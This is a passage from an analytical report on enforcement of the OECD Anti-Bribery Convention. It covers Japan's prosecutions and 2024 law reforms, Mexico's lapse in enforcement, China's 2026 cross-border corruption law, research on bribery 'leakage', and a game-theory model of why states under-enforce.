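Prosecutors in Tokyo handled most of the cases, and the police had taken part in only one since 2011. The reviewers worried that regular rotation of police officers and prosecutors would disperse what expertise there was. Investigators relied on voluntary interviews and confessions and did not routinely search offices or seize records. This worked when suspects co-operated, as in the case of Japan Transportation Consultants, which had paid $1.6 million in bribes for railway work in Vietnam, Indonesia and Uzbekistan. The company and all three accused executives confessed. It is much harder to convict a company that denies the charges if investigators have not searched its files.

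The penalties were also low. A former senior executive of the car-parts maker Futaba Industrial gave a Chinese official cash and a handbag, together worth about $5,500, to avoid a customs penalty. A court fined the executive ¥500,000, or about $4,400. The company escaped prosecution because its limitation period had expired, while the executive's had been paused while the executive was abroad. The reviewers concluded that Japan's penalties for both companies and individuals did not sufficiently meet the standard of Article 3.

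Japanese law also had a gap in its reach abroad. If a company's foreign employee paid a bribe in another country, Japan had jurisdiction over the company only if the employee had conspired with a Japanese national or someone in Japan. A company could therefore avoid liability by leaving such payments to local staff.

### How the Mitsubishi Hitachi case arose

Mitsubishi Hitachi Power Systems was supplying a power plant project in Thailand when its cargo got stuck. According to prosecutors, a Thai transport ministry official demanded money to speed up clearance, and in February 2015 three company executives arranged to pay 11 million baht, about $357,000.

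The case came to light because a whistleblower reported the payment internally. The company investigated, confirmed the story and reported itself to prosecutors in Tokyo, who opened an investigation the same year.

In June 2018 Japan introduced its "Agreement Procedure", under which a suspect can receive lenient treatment for helping prosecutors build a case against someone else. Mitsubishi Hitachi became the first company to use it for foreign bribery. It handed over documents from Thailand, made its staff available for interviews and had them testify about the internal investigation. In return, prosecutors did not charge the company, and it paid no penalty. They charged the three executives in July 2018. Two pleaded guilty and in March 2019 received suspended prison sentences of 18 and 16 months. The third, who had managed the power plant project, denied the charges and was still on trial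 in June 2019.

This is almost the reverse of France's first settlements, in which the companies paid but no individual had been sentenced by late 2021. The Japanese agreement produced convictions but did little to make bribery unprofitable for the company. Prosecutors had the agreement read into the court record, yet Japan refused to give the Working Group's examiners a copy, citing confidentiality.

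Japan concluded three cases between 2011 and 2019. Mitsubishi Hitachi and Japan Transportation Consultants reported themselves, and police discovered the Futaba bribe while investigating the company for other offences. None of the cases began with an embassy, a tax inspector or an auditor. A system that relies on self-reporting needs to give companies a reason to come forward. The reviewers asked Japan to publish a policy on how it would treat companies that did, and Japan replied that prosecutors should decide case by case.

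### What repeated reviews changed

The Working Group has raised many problems with Japan more than once. The table shows when reviewers reported some of the main ones and what Japan did about them.

| Problem | Review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Four investigations had ended, mainly because Japan lacked jurisdiction over its nationals' bribery abroad | Phase 2bis, 2006 | Japan had this jurisdiction by Phase 4, but with the gap for foreign employees |
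| No power to confiscate the proceeds of foreign bribery, and no offence of laundering them | Phase 3, 2011 | Law changed in June 2017 |
| Gap for foreign employees, low maximum fines and short limitation period | Phase 4, 2019 | Nothing done by October 2021; new law in force since April 2024 |
| Whistleblower law did not cover directors and managers | Phase 4, 2019 | Law amended in 2020, with effect from June 2022 |
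| No penalty for retaliating against whistleblowers | Phase 4, 2019 | Not fixed by October 2021 |
| Too few investigations and prosecutions | Phase 3, 2011, and Phase 4, 2019 | Two individuals sanctioned in minor cases between mid-2019 and mid-2021 |

UNSW's *Serious Concerns Remain over Japan's Enforcement of Foreign Bribery Law* includes the 2011 requests in its list from the Phase 3 review. Two years after that review, Japan had fully carried out six of the review's 18 recommendations. By then the Working Group had written to ministers and sent a technical mission. It later wrote to ministers twice more, issued two public statements, had Japan draw up an action plan and, in June 2016, sent a high-level mission. The law on confiscation and money laundering followed a year later.

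The next round, Phase 4, began much the same way. The review prioritised four recommendations: higher fines for individuals, higher fines for companies, a longer limitation period and jurisdiction over companies whose foreign employees pay bribes. In January 2020 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which issues the official guidelines on the foreign bribery offence, set up a study group to consider whether the law needed changing. The study group found no consensus for reform and considered the four recommendations unfounded and irrelevant to Japan. In 2020 the chair of the Working Group wrote to four Japanese ministers and received no official reply.

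By October 2021, Japan had fully implemented seven of 51 recommendations, partly implemented 23 and not implemented 21, according to the OECD's *Phase 4 Two-Year Follow-Up Report* (2021). Apart from the two cases that had ended in sanctions, Japan had given the Working Group no information about its investigations since 2019, despite repeated requests. The Working Group decided to send another technical mission, publish a statement explaining why, invite Japan's ambassador to a meeting and ask for a report on the four priorities by March 2022.

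Japan then changed course fairly quickly. The OECD Working Group on Bribery recorded that by June 2022 Japan was preparing legislation on all four. The technical mission visited that November. According to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026*, a guide for lawyers, an advisory body of the economy ministry proposed the changes in March 2023, explicitly in response to the OECD. Japan had adopted the law by June 2023, when the Working Group considered its fifth expedited report.

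Japan's reversal is better evidence that peer pressure works than the Slovak or Latvian record. A ministry's study group had considered the recommendations and rejected them, but the government reversed itself within eight months of the Working Group's stronger measures. Japan had long been an OECD member, so unlike Latvia it did not change its law to gain admission.

The amendments took effect on 1 April 2024. They raised fines, lengthened prison terms and the limitation period, and widened corporate liability, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan*, a law firm's note on the changes. Japan can now punish foreign employees of companies headquartered in Japan for bribes paid anywhere in connection with the company's business, according to Chambers.

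In the railway case, suppose that state A is Japan and that a citizen of B who works directly for the parent company arranges the bribe from B. Before 2024, Japan probably could not have prosecuted if nobody in Japan and no Japanese national was involved, but now it can. If the citizen works only for the subsidiary, which is incorporated in B, the new rule may still not apply, because the subsidiary's main office is not in Japan.

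It will take some time to see whether the new law leads to more cases. Criminal laws do not normally apply to earlier conduct, and the verdict in the Thai case came four years after the bribe, even though the company had reported it within months. Longer limitation periods should save some cases that prosecutors would once have had to drop, but they will not help with bribes that go undetected.

### Mexico's shrinking caseload

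Mexico joined the Convention in 1999. The OECD's *Monitoring and evaluation* page lists reports on Mexico from 2000, 2004, 2007, 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2023. In 2011, reviewers urged Mexico to give criminal enforcement more priority and to provide investigators with enough resources and expertise to pursue every allegation seriously, according to ECG's *The OECD acknowledges progress made, and says Mexico should further prioritise fighting* (2011). In the 2018 Phase 4 review, reviewers again told Mexico to give foreign bribery more priority (Jaeger, 2018).

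After that, enforcement declined. The OECD's public statement *Mexico should urgently address long-standing concerns over foreign bribery enforcement* (2022) noted that Mexico was conducting fewer investigations than in 2018 and that no case had ever gone past the investigation stage. Mexico had fully carried out only one of its Phase 4 recommendations, which was to make officials aware of their duty to report suspected foreign bribery. A year later the Working Group welcomed a bill to protect whistleblowers but noted that Mexico had scaled back enforcement.

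In March 2025 Mexico presented an action plan for two recommendations, one on whistleblower protection and one on corporate liability. According to the Working Group's record, members welcomed the plan but were concerned that Mexico had no foreign bribery investigations. They asked Mexico for a written report in December 2025 on the plan and on enforcement, after which they might consider further measures.

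Better protection for whistleblowers could bring cases to light, since a whistleblower exposed the Thai bribe. Corporate liability would let prosecutors charge companies as well as individual employees. But Mexico could complete both parts of the plan without opening an investigation, as the Slovak Republic passed its corporate liability law without bringing a case. The Working Group can also verify that a legislature has passed a bill much more easily than it can judge whether police are looking for bribes.

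### Measures against Slovenia, Poland and Peru

The Working Group was also putting pressure on three other parties in early 2025, with modest results by March:

- **Slovenia** had not fully carried out any of its 31 Phase 4 recommendations two years after the review, according to the Working Group. In February 2025 it received a combined technical and high-level mission, at which the government committed itself to legislative reforms. The Working Group asked for a written report in March 2026.
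- **Poland** was the subject of a public statement in December 2024, in which the Working Group was "gravely concerned" about its lack of progress and asked for an action plan, according to MLex's *Poland's lack of progress in anti-bribery 'gravely' concerning, OECD group says* (2024). The Working Group judged the plan insufficient in March and asked for a new one by June, with specific actions and dates.
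- **Peru** received a high-level mission in January 2025 about prosecutors' independence and changes to its laws. The government expressed its commitment to dealing with these concerns and pointed to some developments since the mission. The Working Group wanted a written update in June, including on enforcement.

The missions had therefore produced promises from two governments, and the public statement had led to an inadequate plan. The measures may still work, since Japan's law on confiscation came five years after the first letters to its ministers. But the process is slow, and a government can slow it further by promising reforms and then reporting that they are still under way.

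In 2025 the OECD launched a public dashboard that makes such delays easier to see. It marks a problem in yellow if additional measures have been pending for less than five years and in red if they have been pending for longer, according to Anti-Corruption Portal's *Interactive Dashboard to Monitor Implementation of OECD Foreign Bribery Convention Launched* (2025).

The steps the OECD lists against Japan up to 2019 do not include two harsher measures, a due diligence warning and suspension from the next phase. The Working Group's summary records for June 2022, March 2023, June 2023 and March 2025 do not mention either measure being taken against any party. The Working Group adopted a reference document on how to issue a due diligence warning only in March 2023, and revised it that June. It had threatened Britain with such a warning in 2008, two years before Parliament passed the Bribery Act.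 But such a threat loses force if governments come to believe that the Working Group will never carry it out.

### How to read an empty record

A country may have no foreign bribery cases because its companies do not pay bribes, because the authorities do not find out about them, or because the authorities know of allegations and do not pursue them. The Mexican think tank IMCO considered the first two explanations for Mexico in *Cohecho internacional* (2021). It thought the evidence pointed to undetected bribery, because Mexican institutions had limited capacity to detect and investigate foreign bribery.

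The best evidence on whether a country's companies pay bribes abroad comes from outside that country, such as press reports and prosecutions in other countries. Foreign authorities have punished major Japanese companies for foreign bribery, so Japan's few cases cannot be explained by a lack of bribery. That explanation is more plausible for a country like Iceland, which has 0.04 percent of world exports and may have had very little bribery to find. Mexico exports much more, and its authorities were suspicious enough to open investigations before 2018, so it probably had some bribery to find.

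Reviewers can test how well a country detects foreign bribery by comparing the allegations that outsiders know about with those the authorities found themselves. Japan does badly. By 2021 its two export credit agencies had never detected a case, and no known investigation had started from an auditor's report. In at least one concluded case, the auditors had flagged the payment as suspicious but had not reported it to the authorities.

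Poor detection, however, cannot explain why Japan left 16 known allegations uninvestigated. Some were too old or too vague, but others were delayed for years because a ministry had not passed them on. According to Chambers, Japanese authorities uncover numerous domestic bribery cases every year and arrested executives of well-known companies over the Tokyo Olympics. Foreign cases are harder because much of the evidence is abroad, but Japan clearly has investigators who can handle corporate bribery. The low priority Japan gave foreign cases therefore probably explains much of why there are so few. The 2024 amendments should make this easier to judge, because prosecutors can no longer cite the old limitation period or the gap for foreign employees when they drop a new case.

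The evidence on Mexico is less clear. Investigations fell to zero while the Working Group was asking for more of them. This suggests a lack of will, but a loss of staff or expertise could also explain the decline. To tell the two apart, reviewers would need to know how many investigators worked on foreign bribery, what they did in the cases they closed and why they closed them.

Finland had also sanctioned nobody for foreign bribery by the end of 2021, but its prosecutors had taken cases to court and lost them. The OECD counted acquittals of 18 individuals and four companies. Three other people had received sanctions for related offences. Counting only sanctions makes Finland look the same as Mexico, although Finland had trouble proving cases, not starting them.

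## China, a large exporter outside the Convention

China, the world's largest exporter, is not a party to the Convention, so it does not have to explain missing cases to the Working Group as Japan and Mexico have. Chinese companies build railways, ports and power plants in many of the countries where companies from the parties compete, and an official who cannot get a bribe from a German bidder may get one from a Chinese bidder. If that happens often, enforcement by the parties mainly changes which companies pay bribes.

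On 6 November 2026 China adopted its first law on cross-border corruption. The law covers bribes that Chinese companies pay abroad, but it also forbids anyone in China to give foreign investigators evidence without official approval.

### Where the bribes go when the parties enforce

Researchers call this problem leakage, a term from climate policy, where a limit on emissions in one country can move factories, and their emissions, to another. *"Leakage" in international regulatory regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal model of how the Convention could have a similar effect. Companies bound by the treaty bribe less because they risk prosecution at home. Companies outside it then have a better chance of winning business through bribery, and the less productive among them are the most likely to try.

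Suppose a company could earn €12 million from a railway contract, before subtracting a €4 million bribe that it must pay to an agent in advance. If it expects three equally strong rivals to bribe as well, it has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth €3 million on average, which is less than the bribe costs. If two of the rivals come from party states and drop out for fear of prosecution, the chance rises to one in two and is worth €6 million, which makes the bribe profitable on average.

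The model grew out of a puzzle in Vietnam, which Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) describe in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*. After the Phase 3 reviews began in 2010, bribery fell sharply among foreign companies from party states and rose just as sharply among those from other states. Chapman and colleagues used the Vietnamese data to test some of their model's secondary predictions. They could not test its main prediction, that leakage grows with competition, because they lacked worldwide data on bribes and on which companies competed with each other.

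Crippa and colleagues tried to do that. They collected more than a thousand alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019, and included only those discovered by someone outside the briber's home state. Otherwise, companies from countries with harder-working prosecutors would have seemed more corrupt. They then compared companies from parties that had gone through Phase 3 with all other companies, before and after the reviews. Bribery fell by 135 percent more in the first group than in the second. The figure can exceed 100 percent because it combines a fall in one group with any rise in the other.

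To separate the two, they used trade data to measure how much the groups competed in third countries. Where they hardly competed, bribery by companies from the reviewed parties fell by about its previous average, or almost to zero. Where they competed most, the other companies added nearly two cases for every one that disappeared. This second result applies only to the highest level of competition, so it does not mean that the Convention has increased bribery overall.

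The study is limited to bribes that came to light, and foreign authorities may have looked harder at Chinese companies as those companies expanded. States also choose whether to join the treaty, and those that joined may differ from the rest in ways that affect how their companies behave. Crippa and colleagues partly address this by also comparing parties that had been through Phase 3 with parties still waiting for it. The United States was also prosecuting many foreign companies in those years, so American prosecutions may explain part of the effect that Crippa and colleagues attribute to Phase 3.

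Other evidence suggests that leakage is incomplete. Christensen and colleagues found that investors from countries outside the Convention did not fully replace the investment that the parties' companies withdrew, although investment figures do not show who paid bribes. *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*, a summary of the leakage research from the Duke Center for International Development, argues that the results do not make the Convention a failure. It recommends that such treaties include as many relevant states as possible and have strong enforcement procedures from the start.

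The same company can also still win the contract while someone else pays the bribe. Crippa and colleagues suggest that the Convention may have led companies to subcontract more work to partners from countries that have not joined it. In the railway case, the parent could replace its subsidiary with an independent local firm that pays the official and takes a share of the profit. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the parent knew what its partner was doing.

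### The 2011 offence and the UN reviews

In 2011 China amended its Criminal Law to make bribing foreign officials a crime. The offence applies to companies as well as individuals, but it covers only giving property to gain an improper commercial benefit, whereas Article 1 of the Convention also covers offers and advantages of any kind. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026) notes that prosecutors have rarely charged anyone with the offence.

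Li and He (2026), writing for the state-run Global Times in *China adopts cross-border anti-corruption law, 'a governance milestone with global insights'*, report that China investigated 505 cross-border corruption cases in 2025, but do not say how many involved bribes to foreign officials. They also report that between 2015 and 2024, the Sky Net operation brought back 14,048 fugitives from more than 120 countries and regions and recovered about $9.9 billion. China can evidently pursue corruption cases abroad, but it has put most of its visible effort into suspects who fled the country and the money they took.

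China met a duty under a different treaty, the United Nations Convention against Corruption, when it made foreign bribery a crime. China ratified that convention in 2006, and Article 16 requires parties to criminalise the bribery of foreign officials in international business. Almost every state, including India, belongs to the convention. It also covers officials who solicit or accept bribes, the prevention of corruption and the return of stolen assets.

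The parties to the UN convention also review one another, with two states examining each country. The table compares these reviews with the OECD's.

| | UN review | OECD Phase 4 review |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | Only if the reviewed state agrees | Part of the standard procedure |
| People outside government | The reviewed state decides whether to include them | Examiners question them in panels |
| Publication | A summary; the full report stays confidential unless the state releases it | The full report |
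| Veto | The reviewers and the reviewed state must agree on the report | The reviewed state cannot block the report |

Most states accept a visit, so the two procedures differ less in practice than in their rules. Some states also promise more openness. Newman (2026) reports in *Dominican Republic Signs The UNCAC Review Transparency Pledge* that the Dominican Republic made such a promise in September, at the request of a coalition of civil society groups. The coalition has to collect these pledges one at a time because the rules leave most of the decisions to each government.

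Foreign bribery is also a small part of the UN reviews, since the treaty has dozens of other provisions. The UN reviewers have no counterpart to the Matrix, the OECD's list of public allegations. China can therefore complete its UN reviews without explaining what it did about a particular company accused of bribery in Africa or Asia.

### What the 2026 law requires

China's legislature made a law on cross-border corruption a priority in 2023, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws, published a draft on 28 August 2026. Xinhua's *China passes law to prevent, punish cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee adopted the law ten weeks later, after two readings, and that the law took effect the same day. The final text is 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国反跨境腐败法* (2026).

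The law defines cross-border corruption as any of the following:

- bribes to foreign officials by Chinese citizens, companies and their subsidiaries, or by foreigners acting in China
- bribes to Chinese officials or state bodies by people and companies from abroad
- other corruption abroad by Chinese citizens and companies, such as embezzlement, abuse of power and wasting state money
- similar corruption that takes place at least partly abroad and has effects in China
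- the flight of suspects abroad and the transfer of corrupt assets across the border

Only the first of these is foreign bribery as the Convention defines it. The law creates no new crimes, so prosecutors must still use the 2011 offence. A parent company is not guilty of a subsidiary's bribe merely because the definition includes subsidiaries.

The most substantial new duties concern prevention. They apply to Chinese companies with branches, subsidiaries or investments abroad, and to the Chinese branches and subsidiaries of foreign companies. These companies must assess their corruption risks, keep truthful accounts, maintain an internal reporting channel, train staff and check the agents they hire. Chinese companies must also make their foreign subsidiaries follow the same rules on agents. State-owned companies must control the risks in their major projects and important posts abroad, for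 example by directly appointing the financial officers there and rotating staff.

Officials who worked on the law told the People's Daily that China had for the first time turned compliance from a policy into a legal duty. *以法治思维和法治方式开展跨境腐败治理* (李, 2026) reports their figure of more than 50,000 Chinese enterprises abroad.

If the railway-signal maker were Chinese, its failure to ask about the agent's 5 percent commission would probably breach these duties, even if nobody at headquarters knew of the bribe. The consequences are less clear. Under the August text, translated by Global Law Office as *Law of the People's Republic of China on Anti-Cross-Border Corruption (Draft)*, the authorities first order a company to correct its failings, and can suspend its business or revoke its licences only if it refuses. The French duty to prevent corruption is similarly lenient, though losing a licence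 is a far worse penalty than a French fine.

A company that discovers suspected cross-border corruption is to report it to the authorities "in accordance with the law". Lawyers disagreed about whether the draft made this compulsory. Morrison Foerster, in *China's Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026), read it as a duty, while Arnold & Porter thought it unclear. The final law can still be read either way, and its reporting article sets no deadline or minimum amount. A firm duty could bring more cases to light, but it might also remove a reason to come forward. The draft offered lighter administrative penalties to those who confessed voluntarily, and Morrison Foerster pointed out that a compulsory report might not count as voluntary.

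**Penalties for bribery.** Apart from the compliance rules, the law mostly refers to penalties in existing laws. Authorities must confiscate the proceeds of corruption or order the company to repay them. Repeat offenders and those who refuse to give up the money face heavier administrative penalties. The final version extended these heavier penalties to those who retaliate against whistleblowers or witnesses.

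Article 25 bars foreign bodies and individuals from investigating corruption in China, and anyone in China from giving them evidence, data or other help, unless the Chinese authorities consent. If Britain's Serious Fraud Office asked a British company about payments by its Shanghai office, an employee there who sent the records to London without that consent would be breaking Chinese law. But if the company waited for consent, it could lose credit in Britain for co-operating.

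Morrison Foerster found the ban no stricter than existing rules, including a 2018 law on criminal assistance and a 2021 law on data security. The firm thought a company's internal investigations should remain lawful unless a foreign government was in substance directing them. The final law added data to a provision that had mentioned only evidence, materials and other assistance.

Article 6 goes further and allows China to retaliate when a foreign state uses corruption as a pretext to hold China back or improperly applies its own laws abroad. This fits a wider policy. In April 2026 the government had issued the *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), published by Xinhua, which cite national sovereignty, security and development interests. Before the draft appeared, some experts had said the planned law could shield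 Chinese companies from foreign "long-arm jurisdiction", according to The Korea Times' *China eyes cross-border corruption law* (2026).

### Whether foreign bribery cases will follow

The law could support the home-state enforcement that the Convention requires. Its accounting rule resembles Article 8, and it has rules on agents, through whom companies usually pay bribes. It rewards informants and requires auditors, tax officials and financial regulators to report suspicious transactions. China also has its own reasons to act. A state-owned builder that pays a bribe is spending public money, and managers who pay through an agent can easily keep some of it.

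But the law gives investigators little protection when a prosecution would harm the state's interests. The state owns many of the Chinese companies that bid for large projects abroad. The National Supervisory Commission, which leads enforcement, works under the Communist Party, and the law places all anti-corruption work under the Party's leadership. 中国网's *反跨境腐败法草案* (2026), an official summary of the changes before the second reading, lists a commitment to the "overall national security outlook" among the additions. When ministers brought up the Saudi aircraft contract, British investigators could at least cite Article 5 of the OECD Convention. A Chinese investigator in the same position would be working under a law whose purposes include national security and development interests.

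The most likely result is more cases in which a manager defrauded a state company while paying bribes, and few in which bribery won the company a valuable contract and it kept the profit. A prosecution of a large Chinese company for profitable bribery abroad would be good evidence against this forecast, as would regular figures on foreign bribery, separate from the totals for fugitives and stolen assets.

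China's control over evidence also affects cases in other countries. Article 26 lets China refuse help if it is investigating the same case, has already decided it or considers it too old to prosecute. Some of these grounds are common elsewhere, and France too insists that foreign authorities use official channels. The UN convention obliges China to assist other parties, but the convention's reviews give outsiders little way to check whether China does. A Chinese investigation that never ends could therefore delay a foreign one for years.

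Distrust may also limit other countries' co-operation with China. Analysts have warned that Chinese authorities could use the law to pressure dissidents abroad, according to Open Magazine's *China's new anti-corruption law raises fears Beijing could target critics living overseas* (2026). A foreign court that shares this concern may hesitate to grant a Chinese request even in a genuine bribery case.

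### What brings outsiders in

OECD membership requires accession to the Convention, and the prospect of membership has been the most reliable incentive to accede. Latvia joined the Convention while seeking OECD membership, and Ukraine, which also wants to join the OECD, is acceding. Of the three states that asked to accede in 2025, Indonesia and Thailand were already OECD candidates, but Mauritius was not. South Africa had joined the Convention in 2007 without applying for OECD membership, so states may also have other reasons to join. A small financial centre, for instance, could hope to reassure foreign investors.

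Neither China nor India has applied to join the OECD, so neither has this reason to accede. In 2010 they agreed with the rest of the G20 to discuss closer cooperation with the Working Group, but only on a voluntary basis. Neither government appears to have fully explained why it has stayed out since.

The new law suggests some of China's reasons for staying outside the Convention. Article 4 calls for the UN convention to be the main channel for international co-operation against corruption. China controls the publication of its own reviews under that treaty, but it could not stop the OECD from publishing criticism. OECD examiners would also expect details of individual cases, including those against state companies, and would ask whether the Party had influenced them. China is unlikely to welcome this, having just passed a law against foreign interference in corruption cases.

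India, by contrast, would first have to change its criminal law. It ratified the UN convention in 2011, and the government introduced a bill that year to make foreign bribery a crime. The bill lapsed in 2014 when parliament's term ended. The delay suggests that foreign bribery has been a low priority, perhaps because few Indian voters or companies would gain from a law that mainly protects foreign countries and competing bidders.

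Leakage also gives outsiders a reason to remain outside. When another large exporting country joins and enforces the Convention, companies from non-party states face fewer rivals willing to bribe. Existing parties gain from wider membership, but the last states to join would give up an advantage that had grown with each earlier accession. The Convention offers them little in return, since it does not require members to give one another better access to contracts or markets.

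Companies can face some outside pressure even if their home state has not joined the Convention. The World Bank can exclude a company from projects it finances, wherever the company is based, and it has excluded many Chinese ones. British and American prosecutors can also bring cases against some of them. American cases helped persuade France to settle with its companies at home, and China could be persuaded in the same way, but only if its companies faced a serious risk of prosecution abroad. The American guidelines of 2025 favour cases against foreign companies that take business from American ones, yet none of the companies that the Justice Department publicly charged or settled with between the end of the pause in enforcement and July 2026 was Chinese.

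## Why enforcement is concentrated in a few states

Companies from many states that joined the Convention run little risk of prosecution at home for bribing foreign officials, as do companies from China, which has not joined. By the end of 2024, according to the OECD, the parties had sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings and had imposed another 201 sanctions in administrative and civil proceedings. Germany and the United States imposed most of the criminal sanctions. Sixteen of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind.

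### How unequal the record is

The table compares sanctions with exports, using the OECD's country figures for the end of 2021, when the Convention had 44 parties. A later OECD brief extends the data to the end of 2025. The export column shows each state's share of the parties' combined exports, and the other columns cover only criminal proceedings.

| Party | Share of parties' exports | Individuals sanctioned | Companies sanctioned |
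|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14% | 122 (18%) | 155 (59%) |
| Germany | 11% | 354 (52%) | 12 (5%) |
| Japan | 5% | 13 (2%) | 2 (1%) |
| France | 5% | 23 (3%) | 23 (9%) |
| United Kingdom | 5% | 25 (4%) | 16 (6%) |
| Switzerland | 3% | 14 (2%) | 12 (5%) |
| The other 38 | 56% | 136 (20%) | 44 (17%) |

The large German and American totals both need some discounting. Germany's includes people whose proceedings were dropped after they met conditions, such as a payment to charity, and some of them had committed related offences rather than foreign bribery itself. About a third of the companies in American cases have been foreign, so the American total overstates how strictly the United States polices its own exporters. Hungary, one of the other 38, sanctioned 26 individuals, more than Britain or France, but its cases all came from one investigation, into the telephone company Magyar Telekom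 (Acorn and Allen, *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, 2021).

The 17 parties that had imposed no sanctions by the end of 2021 were mostly small exporters. Together they accounted for 9.5 percent of world exports, and Ireland, Mexico and Turkey made up more than half of that. Finland, Greece and Turkey had taken cases to court, but every completed case had ended in acquittal.

Acquittals are common outside Germany and the United States, the two leading countries. By the end of 2021, courts and prosecutors in the other parties had sanctioned 211 individuals, and courts had acquitted 141, or four in ten of the defendants whose cases had ended. Many more cases never reached an outcome. Thirty-five parties had a total of 481 open investigations, but only 12 parties had criminal proceedings under way.

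The number of parties that have punished foreign bribery has grown slowly. Compliance Week reported that by the end of 2011, 14 parties had imposed criminal sanctions for it on 210 individuals and 90 companies and other entities. Ten years later, 25 parties had. The totals for individuals in those two years are hard to compare because Germany changed its counting method in between.

Since 2021 the parties have sanctioned fewer individuals and more companies. They sanctioned about 30 individuals a year up to 2021 and about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024. Based on the OECD's totals, the number of companies sanctioned rose from between 11 and 12 a year to 17 over the same periods. The OECD thinks wider use of non-trial resolutions explains much of this shift.

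### Ratings that take exports into account

When a country exports more, its companies have more opportunities to pay bribes abroad, so it should have more cases. Transparency International rates countries on whether they investigate, charge and punish foreign bribery in proportion to their share of world exports. The best rating is "active", followed by "moderate", "limited" and "little or no" enforcement.

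The OECD's figures allow a simplified version of the calculation. Switzerland had sanctioned 12 companies by the end of 2021 and had 2.07 percent of world exports, a ratio of 5.8 companies per percentage point. The ratio is 17.2 for the United States, 7.2 for France, 5.1 for Britain, 1.7 for Germany and 0.6 for Japan. Latvia had sanctioned only one company, but its ratio is 11.1, well above France's, because it had just 0.09 percent of world exports. The ratio is therefore close to meaningless for very small exporters, since a single case moves them from the bottom of the list to near the top.

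Transparency International's own ratings also count investigations and charges, and they reflect recent activity. Its *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022) covered 43 parties to the convention plus China, India, Hong Kong and Singapore, and rated only Switzerland and the United States as active. Britain, which scores close to Switzerland on the simplified measure, had just dropped to moderate. Thirty-eight of the 47 jurisdictions, together accounting for 55 percent of world exports, had limited enforcement or less.

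According to Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25*, the number of active enforcers rose from four in the 2014 edition to seven in 2018, then fell to two. Active enforcers' share of world exports stayed above 20 percent from 2009 until it began to drop in 2020, and by 2022 it was 11.8 percent. The 2022 edition appears to be the latest, so the ratings predate the American pause of 2025. If the United States lost its active rating and no other country improved, Switzerland would be the only active enforcer.

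In 2022 Transparency International called enforcement the weakest since it began measuring, while the OECD later described enforcement as steady. Both can be right, because the OECD adds up all enforcement since 1999, and a running total cannot fall even if prosecutors stop bringing cases. The OECD also counts people instead of schemes, so one large investigation can make a country look active for decades. Its count gives a €10,000 fine the same weight as the Airbus settlement.

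The ratings respond faster but depend on what governments publish about their cases, and governments often publish little. They also treat all exports alike, although some carry a much higher risk of bribery than others.

A third measure, used by Acorn and Allen, is the number of years in which a country completed at least one case, whatever the result. Hungary gets credit for a single year. Finland, which has never sanctioned anyone for foreign bribery itself, completed cases in six of the eight years from 2009 to 2016. The measure is a good test of whether prosecutors are trying, but it doesn't show whether they succeed.

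### Years between the bribe and the sanction

All of these measures describe conduct that is several years old. The gap varied widely in four of the cases told above:

| Case | Bribery or suspect payments | Sanction | Gap from the last payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 2001 to about 2007 | December 2008 | Under two years |
| Mitsubishi Hitachi executives | February 2015 | March 2019 | Four years |
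| SNC-Lavalin | 2001 to 2011 | December 2019 | About eight years |
| Ultra Electronics, Oman | After a contract won in 2011 | May 2026 | Up to 15 years |

Four cases are too few for an average, and all four succeeded. But Mitsubishi Hitachi's four years seems fast, even for a company that reported itself. Ultra also reported itself, and its case took another eight years.

Recent members therefore deserve some patience. Peru joined in 2018, and an ordinary investigation into a bribe paid by a Peruvian company that year could still have been open at the end of 2024. Long investigations don't explain the enforcement records of Mexico and Ireland, which joined much earlier. The time investigations take also weakens the political incentive to enforce, because the government that pays for investigators bears the cost and the complaints from exporters, while a later government may announce the settlement.

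### Two exporters and one contract

Scholars noticed early that parties were passing laws but not enforcing them. Acorn and Allen cite Tarullo (2004) and Gilbert and Sharman (2014) among those who described a widespread lack of enforcement. The usual explanation is that enforcement is a collective action problem, in which each state does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

Suppose a company from state X and one from state Y bid for a railway contract in a third country. The winner earns €12 million before any bribe. A bribe costs €4 million, and only the winner pays it. Each state can spend €1 million to enforce its anti-bribery law, which stops its company from bribing. If both companies bribe, or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one bribes, that company wins. The table shows each state's expected result in millions of euros, which is its company's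 profit minus any enforcement cost.

| | Y enforces | Y does not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| **X enforces** | X 5, Y 5 | X −1, Y 8 |
| **X does not enforce** | X 8, Y −1 | X 4, Y 4 |

If Y enforces, X gets 5 by enforcing against its own company and 8 by not enforcing. If Y does not enforce, X loses 1 by enforcing and gets 4 by not enforcing. X is therefore better off not enforcing in either case, and so is Y. They end up with 4 each, although they would have had 5 each if both had enforced.

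The result depends on the profit (*V*), the bribe (*b*) and the cost of enforcement (*c*). X gains by not enforcing while Y enforces if *V* − *b* is greater than *V*/2 − *c*, that is, if the bribe is less than *V*/2 + *c*, or €7 million here. If officials demanded €8 million, X would get only €4 million by not enforcing while Y did, so each state would enforce as long as it expected the other to. The two states gain from enforcing together only if *c* is less than *b*/2, or €2 million. If *c* is higher, both would prefer to let their companies bribe, because the calculation leaves out the people who suffer most, the taxpayers and passengers of the country buying the railway.

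Suppose American prosecutors catch a quarter of the companies that win by bribery and fine each of them €20 million, an average cost of €5 million per corrupt contract. If Y enforces and X does not, X's result falls from 8 to 3, so X does better to enforce and get 5. But if neither enforces, each still gets 1.5, and a state that started enforcing alone would still lose 1. American prosecution has made joint enforcement stable, but it isn't enough to bring it about, because each state has to believe that the other will enforce too.

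A much larger penalty would not necessarily make the home state do more. If the average cost rose above €8 million, bribery would lose the company money, and the company would stop bribing regardless of what its own government did. X could then avoid paying for investigators. The investment study by Christensen and colleagues is consistent with this, since companies invested less in corrupt countries whether or not their home states enforced the law.

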